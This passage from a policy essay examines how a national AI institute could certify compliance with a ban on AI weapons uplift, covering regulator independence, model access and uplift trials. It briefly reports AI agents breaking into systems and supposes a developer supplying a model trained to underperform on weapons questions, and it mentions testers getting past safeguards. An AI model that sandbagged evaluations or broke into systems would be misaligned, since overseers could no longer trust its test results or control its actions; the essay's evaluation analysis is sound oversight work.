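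China would have particular reason to refuse. AISI has ties to British intelligence, and in September Britain announced a partnership with the Pentagon to speed up the use of military AI. The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* also relayed reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. If AISI can't count on seeing a model from a company it already works with, it can't promise another government a complete check.

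Someone else would also have to test Britain's own models. Brazil and Argentina solved a similar problem in 1991 with a joint nuclear agency, under which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. The IAEA also inspects both countries. AISI could arrange a similar exchange with Canada or Japan fairly soon. An exchange between the United States and China would mean letting a rival's testers examine unreleased models, which goes far beyond the exchange of testing practices that Scott Bessent expects.

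## Legal independence: the nuclear standard applied to AI institutes

Other governments have more reason to trust a tester if ministers can't change its verdict, whether it examines its own country's models or an ally's. Nuclear safety law has the most developed international rules on such independence.

### What nuclear law requires

The main treaty is the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), which had 95 parties by April 2024, according to the IAEA (2024). Article 8 requires each party to give its nuclear regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff, and to ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Article 7 forbids anyone to run a plant without a licence and requires a way to suspend or revoke licences.

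An IAEA safety standard from 2016, GSR Part 1 (Rev. 1), is more detailed. IAEA experts assess a country's regulator against it when the country invites a review, though it isn't a treaty. Under the standard, governments must make the regulator "effectively independent" in its safety decisions and keep it separate from bodies whose interests could influence it. The standard also calls for the regulator to be free from political and economic pressure, and bars governments from giving it other duties that conflict with safety.

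The purpose of these rules is clearest if we imagine a minister who wants to get round them. On Monday, Norland's institute finds that a leading model gives 9 points of uplift, but the ban allows only 5. The minister wants a certificate by Friday. Seven protections could stop the minister from getting one.

1. A founding statute. Without one, the minister can close the institute, or give its work to someone else, by announcement.
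2. Separation from bodies that promote the industry. If the minister also runs Norland's AI growth programme, the staff already know which answer their boss would like.
3. Its own budget, so that next year's money doesn't depend on this week's verdict.
4. Protection from dismissal. The director serves a fixed term and can lose the job early only for a reason such as misconduct.
5. Power to act. If the institute can only advise, the minister can thank it for the advice and sign the certificate anyway.
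6. Freedom to publish, because a minister who can bury the result doesn't need to change it.
7. Outside peer review, in which foreign experts check whether the other six work in practice.

The Convention doesn't mention protection from dismissal, which is inferred from the IAEA's rule on political pressure. It does have a form of peer review, in which each party reports at least every three years on how it has met its obligations and the other parties question it. But the debates are confidential, and the public summary needs everyone's agreement, so an outsider may never learn which regulators looked weak. The Convention also has no penalties.

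### Promoting and regulating under one roof

The US Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, and from 1954 it also had to encourage civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. In the mid-1960s its scientists updated an earlier study of reactor accidents and estimated that the worst case could kill 45,000 people. The commission didn't release the work until 1973. At public hearings in 1972, researchers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the emergency cooling systems in reactors it was licensing. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, while a separate agency, later absorbed into the Energy Department, took over weapons and the development of nuclear power.

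Japan made a similar mistake much later. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, created in 2001, was part of the industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and staff moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry. In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

A commission appointed by Japan's parliament interviewed more than 1,000 people and reported in July 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's owner. The nuclear safety agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, but the agency didn't make TEPCO fix the problem. In the 1990s, another Japanese safety body had asked the power companies to draft the explanation of why they needn't prepare for a long blackout.

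Japan was a party to the Convention throughout this time. In 2007, an IAEA team reviewed the safety agency and judged it effectively independent of the part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, although it suggested that the law could make this clearer. So peer reviewers can miss a captured regulator, especially when they visit by invitation and rely on what their hosts show them.

The successor, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, opened in September 2012 and is attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, for five-year terms, and can dismiss them only on grounds listed in the law. As a rule, its staff can't go back to a ministry that promotes nuclear power. In November 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because of a possible active fault underneath, its first refusal under the rules written after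 the accident. One refusal in 12 years is better evidence of independence than an unbroken run of approvals, though it isn't proof.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

The NRC formally had nearly everything on the checklist. It has five commissioners, no more than three from one party, and one five-year term ends each June. *The End of the Independent Agency*, by the law firm Sidley, notes that its members were among those a president could not remove without cause. A president who took office in January and could fill seats only as terms expired would need about two and a half years to choose a majority.

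In February 2025, President Donald Trump ordered independent agencies to send major draft rules to the White House for review. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who said that Trump had given no cause.

Executive Order 14300, from May 2025, went further. It gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 12 months on a licence renewal, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). If the NRC is late, the order limits the fees it can recover. Charging fees is supposed to make a regulator less dependent on politicians, but under this order the NRC would lose money if a careful review overran. The order also directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. Congress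 took a similar job away from the safety regulator in 1974.

In March 2026 CNN saw an internal proposal to cut the NRC's annual inspection hours by 40%, although the inspectors based at each plant would stay. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, compared the political pressure on the agency with the collusion before Fukushima (Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency*). By September the overhaul covered 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter to the NRC's chairman that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published. The letter supports a more efficient NRC but questions whether anyone has worked out how so many changes together will affect safety and independent oversight.

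Some of the pressure came from Congress. A regulator's founding statute protects it from ministers, but not from the legislature that wrote the statute. The bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the NRC to license reactors more efficiently. In May 2026 Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the committee that oversees the NRC, praised the commission for rewriting its mission statement to reflect the need to "rapidly expand nuclear capacity" (EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget* (2026)). The proposed budget for 2027 was nearly $80 million lower than the previous year's. Commissioner Bradley Crowell warned that the NRC was meeting its fast deadlines because it mostly had one application at a time, and that it might struggle once several arrived together (EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act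 Implementation and Increased Efficiency*).

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defends its autonomy by arguing that independence isn't isolation and that growing demand for electricity requires faster licensing (Acharya (2026), in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). He has a point, because a slow regulator isn't necessarily a careful one, and none of this proves that the NRC has approved an unsafe reactor. But a certifier for an AI ban would have to convince foreign governments, which is harder. They would see the dismissed commissioner and the order to encourage the industry, and would have little way of knowing whether the technical staff had resisted the pressure.

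### What the Supreme Court decided

In 1935 the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal without cause. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it overruled that decision by six votes to three. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, for being out of step with his priorities. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so he must be able to remove anyone who exercises it for him.

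The Court decided only the FTC's case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) finds that similar protections at dozens of other agencies are on "precarious legal footing". The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the Court upheld its governors' protection the same day. Clark, Cheuk and Farah's *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in her dissent, named the NRC among the agencies likely to come under the President's control. It also quotes Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor, who strongly doubts that the federal energy regulator would again resist Trump's efforts to favour coal, as it did in his first term.

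The ruling makes it hard for an American AI certifier to meet two items on the checklist together, power over developers and protection from dismissal. The Court left open the possibility that Congress may protect an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". In the Court's view, an agency exercises that power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, for instance by making binding rules or taking companies to court. A certifier that could block a model would therefore almost certainly lose its protection from dismissal. One that could only demand access to models would probably lose it too, since it would be using the law against a private company. A body that tests only the models developers choose to show it is the most likely to keep its protection. Even that is doubtful, because certifying to foreign governments is part of foreign policy, which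 the President conducts.

Congress could also set rules on how many members must be present and how many must agree, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. Suppose Congress created a five-member AI board, with at most three members from one party, and required four votes for any certificate. If the President dismissed the two opposition members, the other three couldn't issue one. The Service warns that such rules can leave an agency unable to act, but for a certifier that may be the better way to fail, since other governments would rather receive no certificate than a false one. The President could nominate more obliging replacements, but the Senate would have to confirm them. The design also depends on the courts letting Congress keep the limit on party membership.

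### The institutes' legal position

AISI's description of itself as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is out of date. In July 2026, the government broke up that department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the government fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. In the same reshuffle, the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption. The Prime Minister's new AI Taskforce, whose purpose includes growth, sits alongside them. The Cabinet Office also shares control of a £500 million fund that invests in British AI companies, according to Raconteur. Placing AISI alongside work to promote AI looks more like Japan's nuclear regulation before Fukushima than after it.

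No Act of Parliament establishes AISI or specifies who appoints its director. Because the institute is part of a department, the Cabinet Office appoints the director under the ordinary civil service rules, which require selection on merit. Those rules give the director some protection, but less than a fixed term set in law would. In 2022, for example, a new Chancellor removed the Treasury's most senior official within days of taking office.

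AISI also makes public statements jointly with ministers. The Cabinet Office issued the press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) with AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department. The release announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models and promised that AI would bring "good growth". In it, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, urged developers not to release systems they can't control. He could only urge them because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found, Britain has no legislative framework for the most advanced AI.

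Britain has given its nuclear regulator more legal independence than AISI. In 2014 Parliament made the Office for Nuclear Regulation a statutory corporation that charges the industry for most of its work. Its sponsoring department was Work and Pensions, which was not responsible for promoting the nuclear industry. An IAEA (2024) peer review of British nuclear regulation has a section on the regulator's independence, but nobody reviews AISI in this way.

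In the United States, no statute appears to establish CAISI under any of its three names. It works under NIST's general powers and takes instructions from the Commerce Secretary. In May 2026 NIST announced that CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with developers to reflect the Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST also described CAISI as the industry's main government contact for testing and research. The bills that would give CAISI legal duties haven't passed, so a future Secretary could change its purpose as easily as Howard Lutnick did in 2025.

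| Checklist item | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | None | Apparently none |
| Separation from promoters | No: the Cabinet Office also leads on AI strategy and adoption | No: it is the industry's main contact, in a department that promotes American business |
| Own budget | No: ministers set it within the Cabinet Office's budget | No: it depends on NIST's funding |
| Protection from dismissal | Ordinary civil service rules | At most, ordinary civil service rules, which *Slaughter* may weaken |
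| Power to act | None over developers | None over developers |
| Freedom to publish | Publishes regularly, but has no legal right to overrule ministers | No legal right, and the administration reportedly stopped it from publishing assessments in June 2026 |
| Outside peer review | None of its independence | None of its independence |

Neither institute fully meets any of the seven requirements. AISI's better reputation comes from how it has behaved and how ministers have treated it, and a new government could treat it differently without changing the law. This weakness matters less for an institute that only does research, as both were set up to do.

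The other institutes, in South Korea, Japan, Canada and Singapore, are in much the same position, and none has power over developers. South Korea's is a partial exception because it has a basis in law. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute and lists its tasks. But the law also promotes the AI industry, and the same minister is responsible for that too. Japan's institute is inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to the industry ministry, the ministry that once housed the failed nuclear regulator. Canada's belongs to the department for innovation and economic development. Singapore's is a university centre, which may give its researchers some academic freedom, but much of its money came from a government agency that both develops and regulates the digital industry.

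### What a nuclear regulator never has to certify

The nuclear rules would be useful in an AI ban partly because outsiders can check compliance with them. A Chinese official can't see a secret test of an American model, but can read the law on who may fire the head of the testing body and find out whether any head has been fired. A ban could include its own Article 8, obliging each party to keep its certifier separate from the ministry that promotes AI. The parties could then question each other's reports, preferably in public, at little cost and without exposing any models.

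Legal protection would also make certificates more informative. In the previous section's example, a rival mainly feared government complicity, and a certificate lowered its estimate of the probability of a breach only from 20% to about 17%. If legal protection led the certifier to refuse a certificate in half of the cases where ministers were complicit, the estimate would fall to about 10%.

But that holds only if the certifier gets to see the offending model. Even with a perfect statute and a fearless director, Norland's certifier could honestly pass every declared model and still miss one hidden in the defence ministry.

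Nuclear law avoids this problem by giving the two jobs to different bodies. A national regulator certifies to its own public that a plant is safe. The Convention covers only civilian plants on land, and it doesn't require the regulator to assure rivals that the state isn't secretly making weapons. In states without nuclear weapons, that job belongs to IAEA inspectors, who don't work for the state. Certifying compliance with a ban on AI weapons assistance is much closer in purpose to the inspectors' work, so proposals that copy the safety regulator adopt good rules written for a different task.

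Norland's voters would also have less reason to demand an honest AI certifier than an honest nuclear regulator, and its government would have less reason to protect the certifier. The people most likely to suffer from lax nuclear regulation live near the plant and vote in Norland. If the AI certifier is lax, the attack may happen on another continent while Norland's companies keep the revenue.

The certifier probably couldn't sign the certificate itself, because governments don't normally let an independent agency speak for the state under a treaty. A foreign ministry would probably send it instead. The safest arrangement would be for the certifier to publish its verdict at home first, leaving out only dangerous details, and for the ministry to forward the same text. Other governments could then compare the two versions and would notice if the ministry sent a certificate when the certifier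 had published nothing.

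## Access to models: voluntary agreements and legal powers

A certifier cannot certify compliance until it is allowed to examine the models, even if no minister can overrule its decisions. Access can range from an ordinary customer's account to the files on a developer's own computers, and different claims in a compliance certificate require different kinds.

### What each kind of access reveals

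| Access | What the certifier learns | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, through an account like a customer's | Whether the safeguards stop dangerous requests in the product people actually use | The claim that the safeguards hold rests on the developer's word |
| A reduced-safeguard version | What the model can do once its refusals are out of the way | A model that refuses well looks the same as one that knows nothing |
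| Internal test records | What the developer tried, including the tests that went badly | The certifier can miss a danger that the developer has already found |
| Weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | What someone could get by retraining the model, and whether the tested copy is the one in use | The certificate may describe a different model, or understate what a thief could do with this one |
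| Models used only inside the company | What employees and their AI agents are working with | The list of models is incomplete |
| Versions changed after release | Whether an update has added abilities or weakened safeguards | The certificate goes out of date and nobody notices |

Suppose testers put 100 questions about nerve agents to a model. Through an ordinary account, the model refuses 97 and gives useless answers to the other three. The version with reduced safeguards answers all 100, and 40 of those answers would help a poisoner. A certifier with only the ordinary account would report that the model is harmless. A certifier with access to both versions would know that the model's compliance depends entirely on its safeguards, and could spend its remaining time trying to break them.

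A certifier that can read the developer's test records doesn't have to rediscover what the developer already knows. The developer may have spent four months testing a model that the certifier gets for two weeks. If 3 of the developer's 500 attempts to get past the safeguards worked, the records show which three. But a developer that expects a certifier to read its records may write less down, so a right to see them is of little use unless the developer is also required to keep them.

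Testers who have the weights can retrain the model, which may remove refusals that clever wording can't bypass. They can also compare hashes to confirm that customers are using the tested version.

Testers don't need permission to examine open-weight models, which anyone can download. The AI Security Institute has measured the hacking skills of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Because the weights are available, British testers can examine some Chinese models more thoroughly than many American ones.

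Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest to find. In its letter to the Prime Minister of 30 November 2026, AISI warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. A certifier that examines only released models could therefore reach the models most likely to break the ban months late.

After a release, a certifier could ask the model the same questions every week through accounts the developer can't trace. If the answers changed, the certifier could demand fuller access to the new version.

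### What AISI and CAISI have

AISI depends on developers' goodwill, because no law lets it demand a model. It has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, but the government doesn't routinely disclose which developers have given it which models. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had let AISI test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A foreign government couldn't tell from AISI's publications which models AISI had asked for and failed to get.

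AISI can get extensive access to models when developers cooperate. On 1 December it reported that it had tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, without the safeguards that usually stop them from helping with attacks, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI plans to test other companies' models, but it will need those companies' agreement.

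CAISI's arrangements are more formal. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with its predecessor in August 2024, giving it access to their models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) noted that the memoranda were not legally binding. The centre has since renegotiated both. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships now "reflect updated MOUs", so the new memoranda are presumably not binding either.

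On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, these also cover testing before and after release and allow tests in classified facilities. Experts from other agencies can take part. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, and by May it had also evaluated some unreleased models.

CAISI therefore has at least part of nearly everything in the table, although NIST's announcement mentions only "information-sharing", not a right to see weights or internal test records. Its coverage is weaker. The five companies NIST named do not include Meta, which also trains advanced models, and NIST did not announce that any of the five had promised to submit every model.

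### How AISI lost access in autumn 2026

AISI had very good access to models in the first half of 2026. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The United States has shown that it can cut off foreigners' access to AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred everyone except American nationals from accessing Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered even foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The department lifted it on 30 June. At a meeting in Seoul, delegates from national institutes asked to see the relevant American information earlier next time (Yoo,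 *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, 2026).

Developers can also stop outside testing. In summer 2026 Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations, which it described on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had disclosed three break-ins by its models a month earlier, so a pause was a reasonable precaution. Under a weapons-uplift ban, though, a developer couldn't decide alone when to stop and resume testing. The certifier would have to agree to a pause or move the tests somewhere safer, and certificates that depended on those tests would have to lapse if the pause lasted too long.

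On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations only. AISI didn't get the model, the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic promoted Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for the life sciences and cybersecurity, so AISI didn't get to test the Anthropic model most relevant to a ban on weapons assistance before its release. Some British officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at the US government's request but had no confirmation, according to an unnamed government source in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

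AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that its "trusted relationships" let it test a range of models representing industry-wide jumps in capability, Mint reported. This is a fair defence of a research programme, which can learn about the industry from a good sample of its models, but a certifier must have access to every model it certifies.

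On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. CNA noted that Politico's sources were an unnamed senior administration official and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to Business Standard, an unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that the models concerned included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had launched two days earlier.

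The American official said that the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy probably also explains what happened with Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations. The policy is also consistent with AISI's early look at GPT-6 Astra, since the Americans may have finished their own review first.

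The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request. Narayan had lobbied for the change, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately comment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but by 11 October Anthropic's American partners had been able to use Mythos 5.1 for 40 days.

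After the reversal, developers could again choose to share models with AISI. As far as the press reports show, the White House had interrupted access through an informal request alone, without a new law or published order.

### The case for voluntary access

Voluntary access is quick to arrange. The American institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic six months after NIST formally established it, whereas Britain still has no access law three years after AISI opened. An agreement is also easier to change than a law. A law drafted in 2024 might have given testers the right to question a chatbot, but not to test hundreds of AI agents working together.

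Voluntary access can also go very deep. In November 2026 OpenAI named four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that would assess its models and safety work from inside the company. Depending on the assessment, they can see partly trained models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A legislature would struggle to list all of this in advance. A reluctant developer would hand over what the law named but wouldn't volunteer other useful sources, such as an engineer who remembers an odd result.

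OpenAI's openness wasn't entirely spontaneous, though, as it followed the break-in at Hugging Face by the company's own agents. OpenAI also said the assessments would support its commitments under the September White House accord. The four groups are mainly examining whether models behave as their developer intends and whether monitoring would catch them if they didn't, and none of the groups' published assignments is about weapons.

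The best evidence for the voluntary system is that developers act on the results. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI had found many vulnerabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with before release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Those repairs may have protected the public more than a certificate would have, and they are evidence that testing works well with developers who want it.

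Supporters also worry that developers would be less candid if they were forced to give access, but the earlier nerve-agent prompt example suggests that a right of access does much less harm if testers can't delay a launch.

### The case for compulsion

An institute can certify a whole country only if every developer cooperates, which becomes less likely under voluntary agreements as the number of developers grows. If each developer has a 90% chance of cooperating fully for a year, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is 73% with three developers and 35% with ten. Leading developers have reputations to protect and established relationships with testers, so those that refuse may be the newer companies the institute knows least about.

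Developers probably wouldn't refuse access at random either, because they often have some idea which models would embarrass them. Imagine 100 models, of which 10 break the ban, and suppose developers withhold 6 of those 10 but only 18 of the 90 compliant ones. About 5% of the 76 models that reach the certifier would break the ban, compared with 25% of the 24 withheld. At that rate, if two of Norland's seven models were withheld, the chance that at least one of them broke the ban would be about 44%, however well the certifier tested the other five.

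Governments sometimes do the selecting instead of developers, as the White House request showed. A government might withhold a model because it wants to repair its own systems first, which is defensible for a few weeks. Other countries would find it hard to tell whether this was the reason or whether the government expected the model to fail.

For these reasons, a certifier needs a legal right of access. In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a British regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Commons business committee has since asked for similar powers, and American bills would make a 30-day government review compulsory. The EU's AI Office already has legal powers to obtain access to general-purpose models.

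Besides obliging developers to "cooperate", useful legislation would have to cover each row of the table, starting with a register of models that includes those in internal use. It would also have to set deadlines, because without them a developer could keep promising to supply a model and never technically refuse. If the law gave a developer ten days to supply a reduced-safeguard version, a certifier could report on the eleventh day that it hadn't arrived.

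Compulsion also has a weakness, because a hostile developer can comply as unhelpfully as possible. It could hide the important test among 200,000 pages of records, or supply a copy of the model trained to do badly on weapons questions. The hash comparison would help catch a substituted copy, and penalties for false statements would make the company's lawyers more careful. But the certifier would still learn less than from a developer that wanted to help.

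A British access law might not have helped AISI much in September either. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model there, but Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers, so it had no British sales to lose. If Washington had imposed a formal export ban instead of making a request, Anthropic might have had to break American law to obey the British one. An American law could have required access for testers from other parties to the ban on AI weapons assistance, perhaps after a fixed period for American review. Anthropic and OpenAI would then have had a legal reason to refuse the White House's request.

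The strongest arrangement would combine legal powers with voluntary agreements. The law would require every developer to provide the minimum access needed for a certificate, and developers could agree to provide more, as OpenAI has done with its four assessors. Companies that already cooperate would have little to lose, because they already provide much of that minimum.

Without such a law, a certifier could still honestly issue a partial certificate. Norland could list the models its testers examined, the access they had to each, and the models they requested but didn't receive. Its rivals would at least know what to ask about, and a developer might hesitate to refuse access if its name would appear on the list.

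## Technical capacity to detect weapons uplift

A certifier that has obtained a model still has to find out how much it would help someone make a weapon. The quickest tests measure only what the model knows, and tests of what people can do with it take months.

### From exam questions to controlled trials

The cheapest method is a set of questions. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 280 questions each on biology and chemistry, covering subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models first beat the biologists in early 2024. The best models have since scored about 60% higher than the biologists, or roughly 61% of the marks.

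A low score on a biology benchmark is useful to a certifier because a model that knows little biology is unlikely to give anyone much help with a biological weapon, but a high score is weaker evidence of uplift. METR (2026) points out that companies used to rule out danger by showing that their models did worse than experts, and that they can no longer do this with most biology benchmarks.

Experts can also probe a model directly by following up vague answers, trying to get past its safeguards and judging whether its advice would work. This may reveal a danger that nobody wrote a question about, but another expert can't easily repeat the conversation. AISI makes part of this work more consistent by scoring the laboratory plans that models write on a ten-point scale, where a plan below five lacks something essential. It then carried out some of the plans in a real laboratory to check the scores.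 Models began to write workable plans in late 2024. AISI also found that safeguards were improving, especially against biological misuse, but it could get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

An agent test gives a model a goal and tools, then lets it work through many steps alone. In May 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). For hacking, this comes close to measuring uplift. If a novice only has to start the agent, and would almost never manage the attack alone, a 60% success rate means an uplift of nearly 60 percentage points. But the agent began with a foothold inside a practice network, and AISI doesn't know how well it would do against a defended company.

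The hacking tests are also becoming too easy for the newest models. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* (2026) reported that the longest task would take a human expert 12 hours, and that the newest models of the time nearly always completed the longest ones. This is a bigger problem for researchers who want to plot a trend than for a certifier, which only needs to know whether a model is over the limit. A test that is too easy can still show that if the limit lies within its range.

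In biology, AI agents can do the computer work, but a person still has to handle the cells. AISI found in 2025 that agents could retrieve DNA sequences from online databases but struggled to assemble a whole design. Agents have since improved. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, cites agents that beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and at laboratory automation.

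Only a controlled trial measures uplift as the ban would define it. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either a model and the internet or the internet alone, then compare the results. In one such comparison, AISI found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9.

Whether a 4.7-fold increase in the odds of success breaches a 5-point limit depends on how many people succeed without a model. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 10% of the internet group succeed, multiplying their odds by 4.7 raises the success rate to about 34%, which is 24 points of uplift and breaches the limit. If only 1% succeed, it raises the rate to 4.5%, which is 3.5 points of uplift, so the model complies.

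The review also cites a 2026 study in which novices using AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' capabilities.

### The trial by Hong and colleagues

Carrying out a laboratory plan takes skills that writing one doesn't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help with those skills too. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, the volunteers could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

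The researchers gave all 153 participants four hours of training in how to use AI. They then randomly assigned 77 of them to work with the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. Nobody told either group which methods or materials to use.

The five tasks resembled stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that can't reproduce on its own. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence of steps, and the researchers preregistered the share of people who completed all three as their main result. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the completion rate for each task.

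| Task | Succeeded with models and internet | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with models and five without completed the core sequence. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

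The researchers afterwards pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. The group with AI also got further through almost every procedure. Hong and colleagues conclude that the benefit was probably modest, and this seems right for people like these using mid-2025 models.

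Basing a certificate on the trial would still be hard. Uplift on the core sequence was −1.4 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from −9 to +6. Norland's limit of 5 points falls inside that interval, so Norland couldn't have determined from a trial of this quality whether the models complied.

The trial was designed for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but few people succeeded. At the observed rates, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A similar trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of 5 percentage points from a starting rate of 6.6%.

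The volunteers may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of those with models never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Using the models more didn't predict success at keeping cells alive, the only task with enough successes to check. AISI's own laboratory studies, however, found that novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed, although the most eager volunteers might have done better anyway.

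A ban that counted only uplift to novices would miss uplift to people who know some biology, who may gain more because they ask better questions and recognise bad answers. No comparable laboratory trial with trained biologists seems to exist. METR expects such trials to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at novel research is hard to define.

Negotiators would also have to decide how much uplift to allow, which measurement alone can't settle. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Governments could reasonably disagree about whether to set the limit there or much lower.

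### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

METR says the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. A certifier that had waited for them would have learned about models that developers had already replaced.

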